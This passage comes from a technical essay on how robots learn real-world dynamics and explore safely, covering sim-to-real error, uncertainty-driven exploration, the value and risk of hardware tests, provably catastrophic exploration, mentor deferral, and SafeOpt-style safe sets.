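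This is good evidence that the data from the task policy were the problem. An episode lasted 45 steps, or less than 6 seconds, so 90 minutes allowed at most about 960 episodes, whereas $H^{16}$ would be about $3 \times 10^{26}$. The experiment is weaker evidence about structural error, because nobody identified what was wrong with the simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that learning from scratch did worse than both transfer methods, but they didn't compare their method with refitting the simulator. An approach like ASID's might have solved the same task.

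Another way to use an inaccurate simulator is to keep its judgement of which situations are promising. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that takes the simulator's estimate of future reward, $V_{\text{sim}}$, and changes the real reward to

$$\bar r(s,s') = r(s) + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s).$$

The robot then optimizes this reward over short stretches of real experience, using the simulator to choose which situations to aim for and the real machine to learn how to reach them. This should work well if the simulator ranks situations correctly, but in the lock it ranks them wrongly. With $\gamma = 1$, leaving scores 0 and staying scores about −0.001 per step, so a robot that looks only a few steps ahead still leaves at once.

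Nothing in Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm limits harm. The exploration policy takes the robot somewhere its task policy would never go, and then the robot acts at random. In the puck experiment, the only deterrent was a one-point reward penalty whenever the puck was off the table. That may be acceptable for a puck, but a walking robot following the same procedure would probably fall often. SOOPER, a later method, limits the expected harm during exploration.

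### Why random pushes are enough for some machines

Small random pushes were enough to learn the balancing robot's dynamics, and Simchowitz and Foster proved that no cleverer method improves the growth rate of regret in linear systems. They also point out that the same approach can take exponentially long in problems with discrete states, such as the lock. A linear system's response scales with the size of the push, so small pushes are enough to predict the response to large ones. In the lock, the first 18 steps give no information about the odds at the nineteenth.

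Random exploration can also miss unknown dynamics when motion is continuous. *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees* (Mania, Jordan and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which the state is a point in a high-dimensional space. At each step, the point's distance from the origin halves, and then the robot adds a push of length at most 1. Beyond a distance of 1.5, different and unknown dynamics apply. If the point starts at the origin and the robot always pushes as hard as it can in the same direction, the distance goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, reaching the unknown region in three steps. Random pushes in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so they typically leave the point about 1.15 from the origin. The chance that enough of them line up to reach the unknown region falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

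Many nonlinear machines have no such hidden region. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* that when the dynamics are a weighted sum of known *real-analytic* functions, random inputs suffice to learn the unknown weights. A function is real-analytic if it equals a power series around every point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. Their examples include a pendulum and a drone. The error in the weights shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, the same rate as for linear systems.

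The proof relies on the fact that a real-analytic function that is zero throughout any small region is zero everywhere. Two sets of weights that produce identical motion near the robot's usual states must therefore produce identical motion everywhere. Musavi and colleagues also construct cases where this fails, including one with infinitely smooth functions that aren't analytic. Contact is a more familiar exception, because a gripper a millimetre away from a puck moves the same way whatever the puck's friction.

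Even for a drone, the result from Musavi and colleagues applies only if the machine is already stable or has a known policy that stabilizes it, and if the engineers know which functions to include in the model. It therefore addresses parameter error, not structural error. They also leave a general formula for the constants in the bound to future work, and for some machines those constants can be enormous. Suppose a model contains both an angle and its sine, with unknown weights. If random pushes move the angle by only 0.01 radians, the two terms differ by less than two ten-millionths. They can be told apart in principle, but with realistic noise this could take longer than the robot's working life.

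### Seeking out what a learned model doesn't know

When random pushes aren't enough, Mania and colleagues have the robot plan a path to a region where its model is uncertain, try to follow it, and refit the model to all the data. Their proof requires a list of known functions and an initial model accurate enough to steer the robot. More recent methods replace the list with a flexible statistical model or a group of neural networks, so engineers don't need to know the form of the equations.

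OpAx, which Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, introduced, learns a model with an average prediction $\mu(x,u)$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma(x,u)$ for each component $j$ of the state. Before each episode, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_j \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_j^2(x_t,u_t)}{\sigma_w^2}\right)\right],$$

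where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This sum is an upper bound on how much the episode can teach. Situations score highly if the model's uncertainty is large compared with the noise, and the task reward plays no part.

To plan such an episode, the robot needs the dynamics that it is trying to learn. OpAx deals with this by planning optimistically:

$$x_{t+1} = \mu(x_t,u_t) + \beta\,\sigma(x_t,u_t)\,\eta(x_t) + w_t.$$

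The planner chooses $\eta$, a value between −1 and 1 for each component of the state, along with the policy. In effect, it plans with the most convenient dynamics within the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts that a shove will move a puck 30 centimetres, give or take 10, and has no data on what happens beyond 38. A planner that uses the average prediction would treat that region as out of reach with this shove, while OpAx plans for a slide of 40 and tries it. If the puck stops at 30, the robot has still improved its estimate of what the shove does.

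According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), policies typically exploit a learned model's mistakes, just as they can exploit a simulator's. In optimistic exploration, a plan that fails because it exploited such a mistake produces data exactly where the model was wrong.

For a broad class of smooth dynamics, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues proved that OpAx's uncertainty shrinks to zero in every situation the robot can reach. The proof requires a *calibrated* model, meaning the true dynamics stay within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction everywhere with high probability. An ensemble can badly violate this requirement, as the three Push-T networks did when their disagreement fell while their errors nearly tripled. OpAx learns from the robot's own data, so it doesn't inherit a simulator's mistakes, but an ensemble of neural networks is still not guaranteed to be calibrated.

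All the OpAx experiments took place in simulation. Exploring by uncertainty clearly beat random actions, but optimistic planning was often only slightly better than simpler planning methods. Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, then used the same approach on a real silicone arm that bends when air fills its six chambers. Learning a model from scratch makes particular sense for soft arms because they are hard to simulate accurately.

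After exploring, the arm reached 20 randomly chosen targets with an average error of 2 millimetres and a maximum of 4.7. A method that had explored only while learning to reach one nearby target had a maximum error of 49.4 millimetres. The comparison is a little unfair, since that method had no reason to learn about distant positions. On the nearby target, all the methods did about equally well, including random exploration. The advantage appeared near the edge of the arm's reach. Zheng and colleagues repeated each method only three times.

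Random actions fail on a soft arm for much the same reason as in the lock. In simulation, independent random commands tended to cancel out, and the arm relaxed back before it could bend far. Five times as much random data still didn't produce good results on the distant target. Holding each random command for longer would have bent the arm further and made a stronger baseline.

A robot can also explore while pursuing its task. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, add the model's uncertainty to the ordinary reward, so the robot maximizes

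$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(x_t,u_t) + \lambda\lVert\sigma(x_t,u_t)\rVert\right],$$

where $\lambda$ now sets how much the robot values exploration. They tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking spot, with a learned model that also incorporated rough knowledge of the car's physics. The car learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. Without the uncertainty bonus, the same method succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was.

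The reward in that test was *sparse*, giving the car little guidance until it was close to the goal. In simulation, when the reward guided the car throughout, the bonus made almost no difference. Engineers can therefore sometimes avoid deliberate exploration by designing a better reward, provided they know what progress towards the goal looks like.

Exploring where a model is least certain about the motion is risky because the model is also least able to predict damage there. In another simulated test by Zheng and colleagues, a model that had never encountered an obstacle predicted that the soft arm would pass through one. A silicone arm can usually survive that mistake, so experiments on these machines mostly don't reveal the risk, but a steel arm moving at full speed might not survive it.

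## Weighing what an experiment teaches against what it may break

A test on a real machine is worth running only if its result could change what the machine does next. Suppose engineers at a warehouse think there is a 0.8 probability that their simulator is right about a new robot. The policy they trained in the simulator will earn 100 if the simulator is right and lose 400 if it is wrong. They also have a cautious policy that will earn 40 either way.

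### What a test is worth

Without a test, the trained policy earns $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 400 = 0$ on average, so the engineers should use the cautious one and earn 40. A perfectly accurate test would let them use the trained policy when the simulator is right and the cautious one when it isn't, earning $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 40 = 88$ on average. The test is therefore worth up to 48.

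If time and wear reduce the test's value by 5, the net gain is still 43. If the test might also destroy the robot, a further loss of 5,000, it is worth running only when the chance of that is below 43 in 5,000, or about 0.9%. If the test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, its value before subtracting time and wear is only about 34, and the limit falls to about 0.6%.

Whether premise 4 holds for this robot therefore depends on a probability below 1%, which is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence, from test results alone, that the risk is under the limit, the engineers would need about 350 tests in a row without losing a robot. Otherwise they have to calculate the risk with a model, and their best model may be the simulator they are trying to test.

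When the risk is small, even short trials can be worthwhile. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot with a matching simulator. They ran ten simulation-trained walking policies on the robot for ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that scored highest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. Luck may explain some of the reordering, but these 100 minutes of trials would probably have changed which policy an engineer chose to deploy.

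### When a robot is too confident to test

Let $p$ be the probability that the simulator is right. Without a test, the trained policy is the better choice when $p$ is above 0.88. The value of a perfect test is then

$$\text{value}(p) = \begin{cases} 60\,p & \text{if } p \le 0.88,\\ 440\,(1-p) & \text{if } p > 0.88.\end{cases}$$

The value peaks at about 53, where the two policies are equally good, and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

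Suppose the robot's own software decides whether to test, using a $p$ of 0.99 that it learned in simulation. It calculates that the test is worth 4.4, less than the 5 it would give up by testing, so it skips the test. If the engineers' figure of 0.8 is accurate, skipping the test earns 0 on average, while testing first would have earned 83. A perfect dual controller that started from the same 0.99 would also skip the test.

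A longer working life doesn't necessarily make the test more valuable either. If the robot has a thousand jobs to do and a failure is obvious, it can try the trained policy on the first job and switch to the cautious policy if that fails. The test then prevents at most one failure, so at 99% confidence the test is still worth only 4.4.

This is the argument for an outside rule that forces the test. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often confident robots are wrong. Among robots that report 0.99 confidence, running the test loses 5 and catching a wrong simulator gains 440, so testing is worthwhile if more than about 1.1% of the simulators are wrong. If the test also has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, the average loss from running it doubles to 10, and the break-even error rate rises to about 2.3%. Engineers can estimate the true error rate from earlier deployments, which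 the robot's software may have no data on.

The rule also has to control what happens after the test. Suppose the test is wrong one time in ten and indicates that the simulator is wrong. A robot that started with a 0.99 probability that the simulator is right will lower it only to about 0.92. That is still above the 0.88 threshold, so the robot will run the trained policy anyway. The test is useless to this robot because neither result would change its choice. A useful rule would switch the robot to the cautious policy after a bad result and keep it there until further tests or an engineer cleared the trained policy.

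### Rules that trigger a test, and their false alarms

The simplest rule is to experiment on a fixed schedule. This suits changes too gradual for anyone to notice. For example, Lupu and colleagues found that their robot wore holes in its feet as it learned to walk. It also ground fine dust off the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction.

Choosing the interval means balancing the cost of tests against the cost of undetected changes. Suppose a change of this kind begins about once in 1,000 jobs and then costs 10 per job until a test reveals it. Testing every $N$ jobs, at 5 per test, has an average cost per job of

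$$\frac{5}{N} + 0.001 \times 10 \times \frac{N}{2},$$

which is lowest when $N$ is about 32. If each test also has a 0.1% chance of causing the loss of 5,000, the best interval is about 45 jobs. Most of these tests will find nothing wrong.

Engineers can also require a test after a known change, such as a new payload, a different floor or a replacement motor. This concentrates testing where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. Some tests will be unnecessary, since many new payloads don't affect the task. The more serious weakness is that a person or sensor has to notice the change. A robot can weigh a new box, but a freshly waxed floor may look the same as it did before.

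A third rule triggers a test when prediction errors exceed a threshold. False alarms are a particular problem with this rule because robots make so many predictions. At 20 a second, a robot makes 72,000 an hour, so if the error exceeds the threshold for one normal prediction in 10,000, the robot will have about seven false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring the errors to persist for several seconds, but this also delays tests when there is a real fault.

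The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each test might break. Suppose a stricter threshold causes one false alarm every 10 hours, real faults occur once every 100 hours, and the alarm catches 90% of them. If every alarm triggers a test, there will be about 11 tests in 100 hours, 10 of them unnecessary. At 5 per test, all 11 cost about 55, while catching the faults saves an average of 396, so testing after every alarm is well worth it. But if each test also has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the same tests cost about 600, which is more than they save.

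This alarm, however sensitive, will miss a fault that doesn't affect ordinary operation, such as the balancing robot's wrong motor strength. A scheduled probe would detect such a fault.

### What learning on hardware has broken

Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) report some of the best figures on falls in *Gait in Eight*. They trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, the HoneyBadger, to walk without first training it in simulation. The policy set the joint angles directly in some runs and adjusted a built-in trotting rhythm in others. One run used soft actor-critic, and the rest used a fast learning algorithm called CrossQ. The times below include evaluation and interruptions to put the robot back on its feet.

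| Task | Controller | Falls | Minutes | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, office | Joint angles, soft actor-critic | 43 | 40 | 0.013 m/s |
| Forward, office | Joint angles | 15 | 25 | 0.85 m/s |
| Forward, office | Trotting rhythm | 38 | 30 | 0.3 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | Joint angles | 19 | 19 | 0.25 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | Trotting rhythm | 39 | 17 | 0.33 m/s |
| All directions, cobblestones | Joint angles | 6 | 25 | Stood still |
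| All directions, cobblestones | Trotting rhythm | 43 | 33 | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways |

In total, the robot fell 203 times in 189 minutes. Bohlinger and colleagues note that every fall requires someone to intervene and can damage the hardware.

The trotting controller never fell during training in simulation, but it fell about 40 times in each run on the real robot. A simulator can therefore be as wrong about the harm of an experiment as about its result. Part of the difference came from a safety feature that stopped the robot when its joints came close to their limits. The trotting motion often triggered this feature, which Bohlinger and colleagues say caused many unnecessary falls.

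In the run with the fewest falls, the robot learned only to stand still, so a low count doesn't mean that learning was safe and effective. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a better measure, the number of falls before the robot's average reward passes a chosen threshold and stays above it. Runs that never meet this condition have no score, so the measure needs to be read alongside the number of successful runs.

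Lupu and colleagues' robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, and its parts cost about $2,200. It learned to walk in 80-minute trials, with five trials per learning algorithm. A leg broke during one trial, possibly because of a missing screw, and the team repaired it within 10 minutes and continued. During development, the team also dealt with a fractured hip cover, cracked leg housings, worn plastic gears and overheating motors. When they deliberately overloaded a cheaper version of the robot, a knee motor shut down after about half an hour at 72°C.

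These repairs were quick because the team had designed the robot for rough treatment. Its motors are oversized, its legs can't hit each other, and its full range of motion lets it keep walking after it rolls onto its back. Even so, Lupu and colleagues shortened the initial period of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly to avoid damage. They warn that protecting more complex robots could take much more effort.

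Some robots can keep learning after serious damage. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) describes a soft robot that learned to balance in a single episode, entirely on hardware. When the researchers buckled half of its actuators or broke them with a bolt cutter halfway through training, it learned almost as well as it did undamaged.

All three robots were learning a task from scratch, which probably exposes the hardware to far more risk than a designed experiment does. Memmel and colleagues' arm needed one exploratory episode, and Sobanbabu and colleagues' robot explored with a controller that could already walk. But each accident can do much more harm on a larger machine, so a small robot's broken leg is a poor guide to the consequences of a humanoid's fall.

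Engineers can also reduce the damage from each fall. *SafeFall* (2025) combines fall prediction with a policy that protects the robot during the fall, using a model of how much damage different parts can take. The researchers tested it on the Unitree G1 humanoid and suggest it would let others try more aggressive control. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) describes a policy, also tested on a real robot, that learned to fall softly and finish in a chosen pose. In the warehouse example, if such protection turned the loss of 5,000 into a repair costing 500, the test would be worth running at an accident risk of up to 8.6% instead of 0.9%.

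Counts of falls and broken legs measure only harm to the robot. A larger machine can also break what it hits or injure somebody, and the risk of such rare events is hard to estimate from a small sample. After 200 falls without an injury, the chance of an injury per fall could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Adding injuries to the same total as motors and working hours is also hard to justify, because the person who gets hurt may gain nothing from the test. It makes more sense to limit the risk of injury separately, for example with a harm budget, and then weigh damage and working hours against what could be learned from each test that stays within the limit.

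### When exploration is certain to end in disaster

Learning stops for ten minutes when a leg breaks, but permanently when an irreplaceable robot is lost. Small risks of irreversible harm also add up. A test with a 0.5% chance of destroying the robot is within the warehouse's limit of 0.9%, but a robot that runs it 200 times has a 63% chance of being destroyed. A company with a thousand robots might accept those losses, but the operators of a single planetary rover couldn't.

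Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved an extreme version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their result applies to any agent (a system that chooses actions and receives rewards) that meets the following conditions.

1. The world never resets. At each step the agent acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and continues from wherever it has ended up.
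2. The agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities as accurately as anyone likes.
3. The agent is *asymptotically optimal*. Let $V^\pi$ be the expected future reward under its policy, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*$ be the most that any policy could earn from the same point. In every computable environment, $V^* - V^\pi$ must shrink to zero with probability 1.
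4. The true environment contains no "heaven". This means that no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would require almost the highest possible reward for good.
5. Destruction remains within reach. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a particular routine, lasting a fixed number of steps, would destroy the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

Under these conditions the agent will be destroyed with probability 1. If the fifth condition fails, the agent eventually has no such opportunities left, and Cohen and colleagues call it *incapacitated*.

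The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it carries out some routine ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the eleventh attempt, after which every reward is 1. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience and behavior are the same in both environments. It therefore misses the rewards that one more attempt would bring in the second environment and isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the third condition.

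An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every such routine without end, including the one that might destroy it. Its chance of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is under 1% after 5,000 attempts, and it keeps falling towards zero.

The third condition compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap. Researchers already knew that agents meeting the stricter standard of low regret fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues showed that even this weaker standard leads to disaster.

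Irreversible harm can also defeat an agent that has only two possible worlds to consider. In the "Heaven or Hell" example from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that, without further assumptions, traps rule out low regret even for a finite set of environments. No experiment can help in "Heaven or Hell" because the only way to test an action is to take it, whereas a gentle shove of the puck provides information about a hard one.

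### Aims that avoid the result

Most of the experiments described so far don't meet the second condition. An engineer who knows that a table's friction is constant and lies between 0.1 and 0.4 can measure it with a few slides and stop, because the thousandth slide wouldn't bring endless reward under any of the possibilities being considered. But this reasoning depends on an assumption about the real machine that may be wrong.

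Another option is to make destruction impossible. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a huge loss of ability for a general-purpose agent, but they don't consider a chess program "incapacitated" because it can't destroy itself. Similarly, a robot arm with weak motors in a padded cell may lose little of the ability it needs for its job. Engineers can also restrict exploration to states from which the robot can recover.

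The agent can also give up asymptotic optimality and stop exploring when it no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this step never comes. At the start, an agent that weighs its beliefs correctly should try the uncertain action. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should take the certain 0.5.

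Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop exploring, given how dangerous exploration can be. The warehouse robot that is 99% confident stops for the same reason, and its mistake is that confidence, not its decision to weigh risks against benefits. An outside rule can correct for the confidence, but if it requires the same potentially fatal test forever, the test will eventually destroy the robot. A schedule of forced tests should therefore use only tests that can't destroy the robot, or eventually stop.

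### Letting a mentor take the risk

Cohen and colleagues also propose a more modest aim: doing at least as well as a *mentor*, a person or trusted controller that can act on the agent's behalf. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to the mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simulated grid with permanent traps, it deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but its survival isn't guaranteed because it can still enter a trap while acting on a wrong belief.

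Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that weakness. Their agent collects its world models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It defers to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

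They proved that this agent also matches its mentor in the long run and asks with a probability that shrinks to zero. Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot driving off a loading dock. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the probability the agent initially assigns to a "doom" model, which matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If $w_E$ is 0.001, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999 for a 99% guarantee.

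The argument mirrors the proof that agents must try everything. Experience can't refute the doom model before $E$ happens, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doom model stays on the agent's list, so the agent's worst-case value for causing $E$ is zero. Engineers don't need to define $E$ or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

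The agent avoids being the first to cause harmless or useful events just as much as harmful ones, so the mentor has to do anything new first. The guarantee doesn't cover harm the mentor causes, and it requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class of models so broad that this is a safe assumption, but nobody can do the calculations for a class that large. They also give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

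Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, calculated how much help an agent needs. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. Let $s_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of getting through the round without catastrophe, and let $m(x_t)$ be the mentor's action. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of getting through every round and its own:

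$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only by asking.

The first result is that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. Each wrong guess might add at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk, but the agent will make about 450,000 of them, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

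Their positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The mentor's advice must also carry over between similar situations:

$$\left|s_t(x, m(x)) - s_t(x, m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

In other words, if the mentor's action was right for $x'$, using it for a nearby $x$ adds little risk. The agent normally follows a learned policy, but asks for help when the input is too far from any earlier one for which the mentor chose the action that the agent is about to take. With inputs described by $n$ numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that

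$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \lesssim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{requests}] \lesssim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}.$$

The agent's total added risk and the fraction of rounds in which it asks both shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. With one number per input and a million rounds, the bounds are 0.01 for the added risk and 100,000 for the number of requests. With 52 numbers per input, as for the arm and puck, they are 0.88 and about 936,000, so the bounds guarantee almost nothing unless the agent asks in nearly every round.

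That model leaves out how one action affects later situations. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to worlds where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Regret now means the total reward that the agent loses compared with the mentor. Both regret and requests grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of values that describe a state. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 requests when $n = 1$ and 880,000 when $n = 52$. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to detect unfamiliar situations perfectly.

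This last requirement is especially hard to meet on a robot trained on the wrong dynamics. If a slippery table looks the same as a familiar one, the distance to the nearest familiar input is zero and the robot doesn't ask for help. The mentor may not know the friction either, in which case the mentor's push is also an experiment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

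A human mentor is also too slow to control many robots directly. The HoneyBadger's policy chooses a new action every 25 milliseconds, so only an automatic controller could take over during a fall. A person can still decide beforehand whether the robot should try a fast turn on wet cobblestones.

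## Keeping exploration where recovery is possible

Engineers can limit the harm from experiments by restricting where the robot may go. The simplest rule, forbidding any action that breaks something, is not enough, because a robot can avoid all damage and still end up somewhere it can't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by whether the robot can return to where it started. They give the example of a novice pilot who at first flies a model helicopter low enough for it to land safely if the motor stops.

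### A rover that has to get home

Suppose a rover explores a map of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can drop any distance without damage but climb only one level at a time. It moves up, down, left or right on the map, and sees a square's height only from a neighbouring square.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 (home) | 3 |
| Bottom | 1 | Not yet seen |

The rover can drop into the bottom-left square without damage, but it can get out only if the unseen square has a height of 2. It can climb from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but not directly from 1 to 3. If all five heights are equally likely, the drop strands the rover with probability 0.8. Moving right first reveals the missing height at no risk. If the height is 2, the rover can then visit all four squares and return home.

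Moldovan and Abbeel imagine an operator recalling the robot at a random time $T$, when it is in state $s_T$. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the robot gets home from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta.$$

The probability accounts for the robot's uncertainty about the terrain. A single return policy has to work across the maps the robot considers possible, because even if every map contains a way home, the robot may not know which way to take.

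Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a lower bound on the chance of returning home and require that bound to exceed $\delta$. The bound is cautious, and in one of their examples it doubles the estimated probability of failure.

They tested the method on height maps of Mars with a simulated rover that could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty about the map by only 3,214 units of entropy over 15,000 steps. The reduction was 7,680 when $\delta$ was 0.98 and 35,975 when it was 0.70, so the rover learned more when it had to be able to return. Few operators would accept the 30% chance of losing a real rover that a $\delta$ of 0.70 allows, but a $\delta$ of 0.98 still more than doubled what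 the rover learned.

### Predictions with an error band

The rover can see a cliff before it drives over the edge, but a robot about to shove a puck has to predict where the puck will stop and how wrong that prediction could be. Many safe exploration methods use a *Gaussian process* to make both estimates. It gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every input $x$.

Engineers first choose a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. With a common kernel, the relationship weakens as the inputs get farther apart, at a rate set by a length scale. Suppose the length scale is 0.4 metres per second, and the robot's prediction of the sliding distance has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres at every speed. The robot then measures one slide with a standard error of 1 centimetre. The prediction's standard deviation falls to 1 centimetre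 at that speed, 4.8 centimetres at speeds 0.2 metres per second away, and 8 centimetres at speeds 0.4 metres per second away. At speeds 0.8 metres per second away, it is still 9.9 centimetres.

The *error band* runs from $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ to $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$. If the true function is as smooth as the engineers assumed, they can choose $\beta$ so that the whole function lies inside the band with high probability, such as 99%. If the function is less smooth, the band may be too narrow to contain it.

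### SafeOpt, one step at a time

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses error bands to search for a system's best setting without testing unsafe ones. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, needs at least one setting that engineers already know is safe. It also needs a limit $h$, below which the measured quantity must never fall, and a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the most that this quantity can change per unit change in the setting. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

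1. Update the error band using all the measurements so far.
2. Add a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies
$$l(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h,$$
where $l(x)$ is the bottom of the error band.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best, and those that could enlarge the set if their true values were at the top of the band.
4. Test whichever of these has the widest band.

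Suppose the setting is the speed of the shove, and the puck starts 80 centimetres from the edge of the table. The measured quantity is the clearance, the distance between the edge and the point where the puck stops, and it must be at least 10 centimetres. The engineers assume that the coefficient of friction is at least 0.1. Then, at speeds up to about 1.47 metres per second, increasing the speed by 0.1 metres per second lengthens the slide by at most 15 centimetres, so $L$ is 150 centimetres per metre per second.

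The robot starts with a shove at 0.5 metres per second, which the engineers know is safe. The true friction is 0.2, so the puck slides 6.4 centimetres and leaves a clearance of 73.6. If the measurement could be off by 2 centimetres, the pessimistic estimate is 71.6. A faster shove at speed $x'$ is allowed if

$$71.6 - 150\,(x' - 0.5) \ge 10,$$

which gives a top speed of 0.91 metres per second. The robot can then test that speed and repeat the calculation.

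| Speed tested (m/s) | Slide (cm) | Pessimistic clearance (cm) | New top speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.4 | 71.6 | 0.91 |
| 0.91 | 21.1 | 56.9 | 1.22 |
| 1.22 | 37.9 | 40.1 | 1.42 |

After three tests, the robot can safely make the 1.4-metre-per-second shove that reaches a target 50 centimetres away. On a table with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the top speed would rise in smaller steps and level off at about 1.15 metres per second, with the puck still more than 10 centimetres from the edge.

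A robot that used the sliding formula could calculate the friction from the first slide and skip the other tests. SafeOpt doesn't use the formula, so it would work even if friction changed with speed, as long as $L$ still bounded how fast the clearance fell. SafeOpt is therefore less vulnerable to structural error than methods that fit a simulator's parameters, but it needs more tests.

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt keeps every test within the limit with a probability chosen in advance. After a finite number of tests, it also finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. They compared it with a simpler algorithm that always tests the safe setting with the highest possible score. On some randomly generated functions, the simpler algorithm did not test low-scoring settings near the edge of the safe set, so the set stopped growing and the algorithm never found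 the better settings outside it.

Their other tests used film ratings and recordings of nerve stimulation in rats, but later papers adapted the algorithm to robots. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a version that doesn't need a Lipschitz constant and treats a setting as safe whenever its entire error band is above the limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allows several safety limits separate from the score, which the puck example needs because the shove with the most clearance isn't the one that hits the target. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular versions leave out the Lipschitz bound. Their safety depends entirely on the error band.

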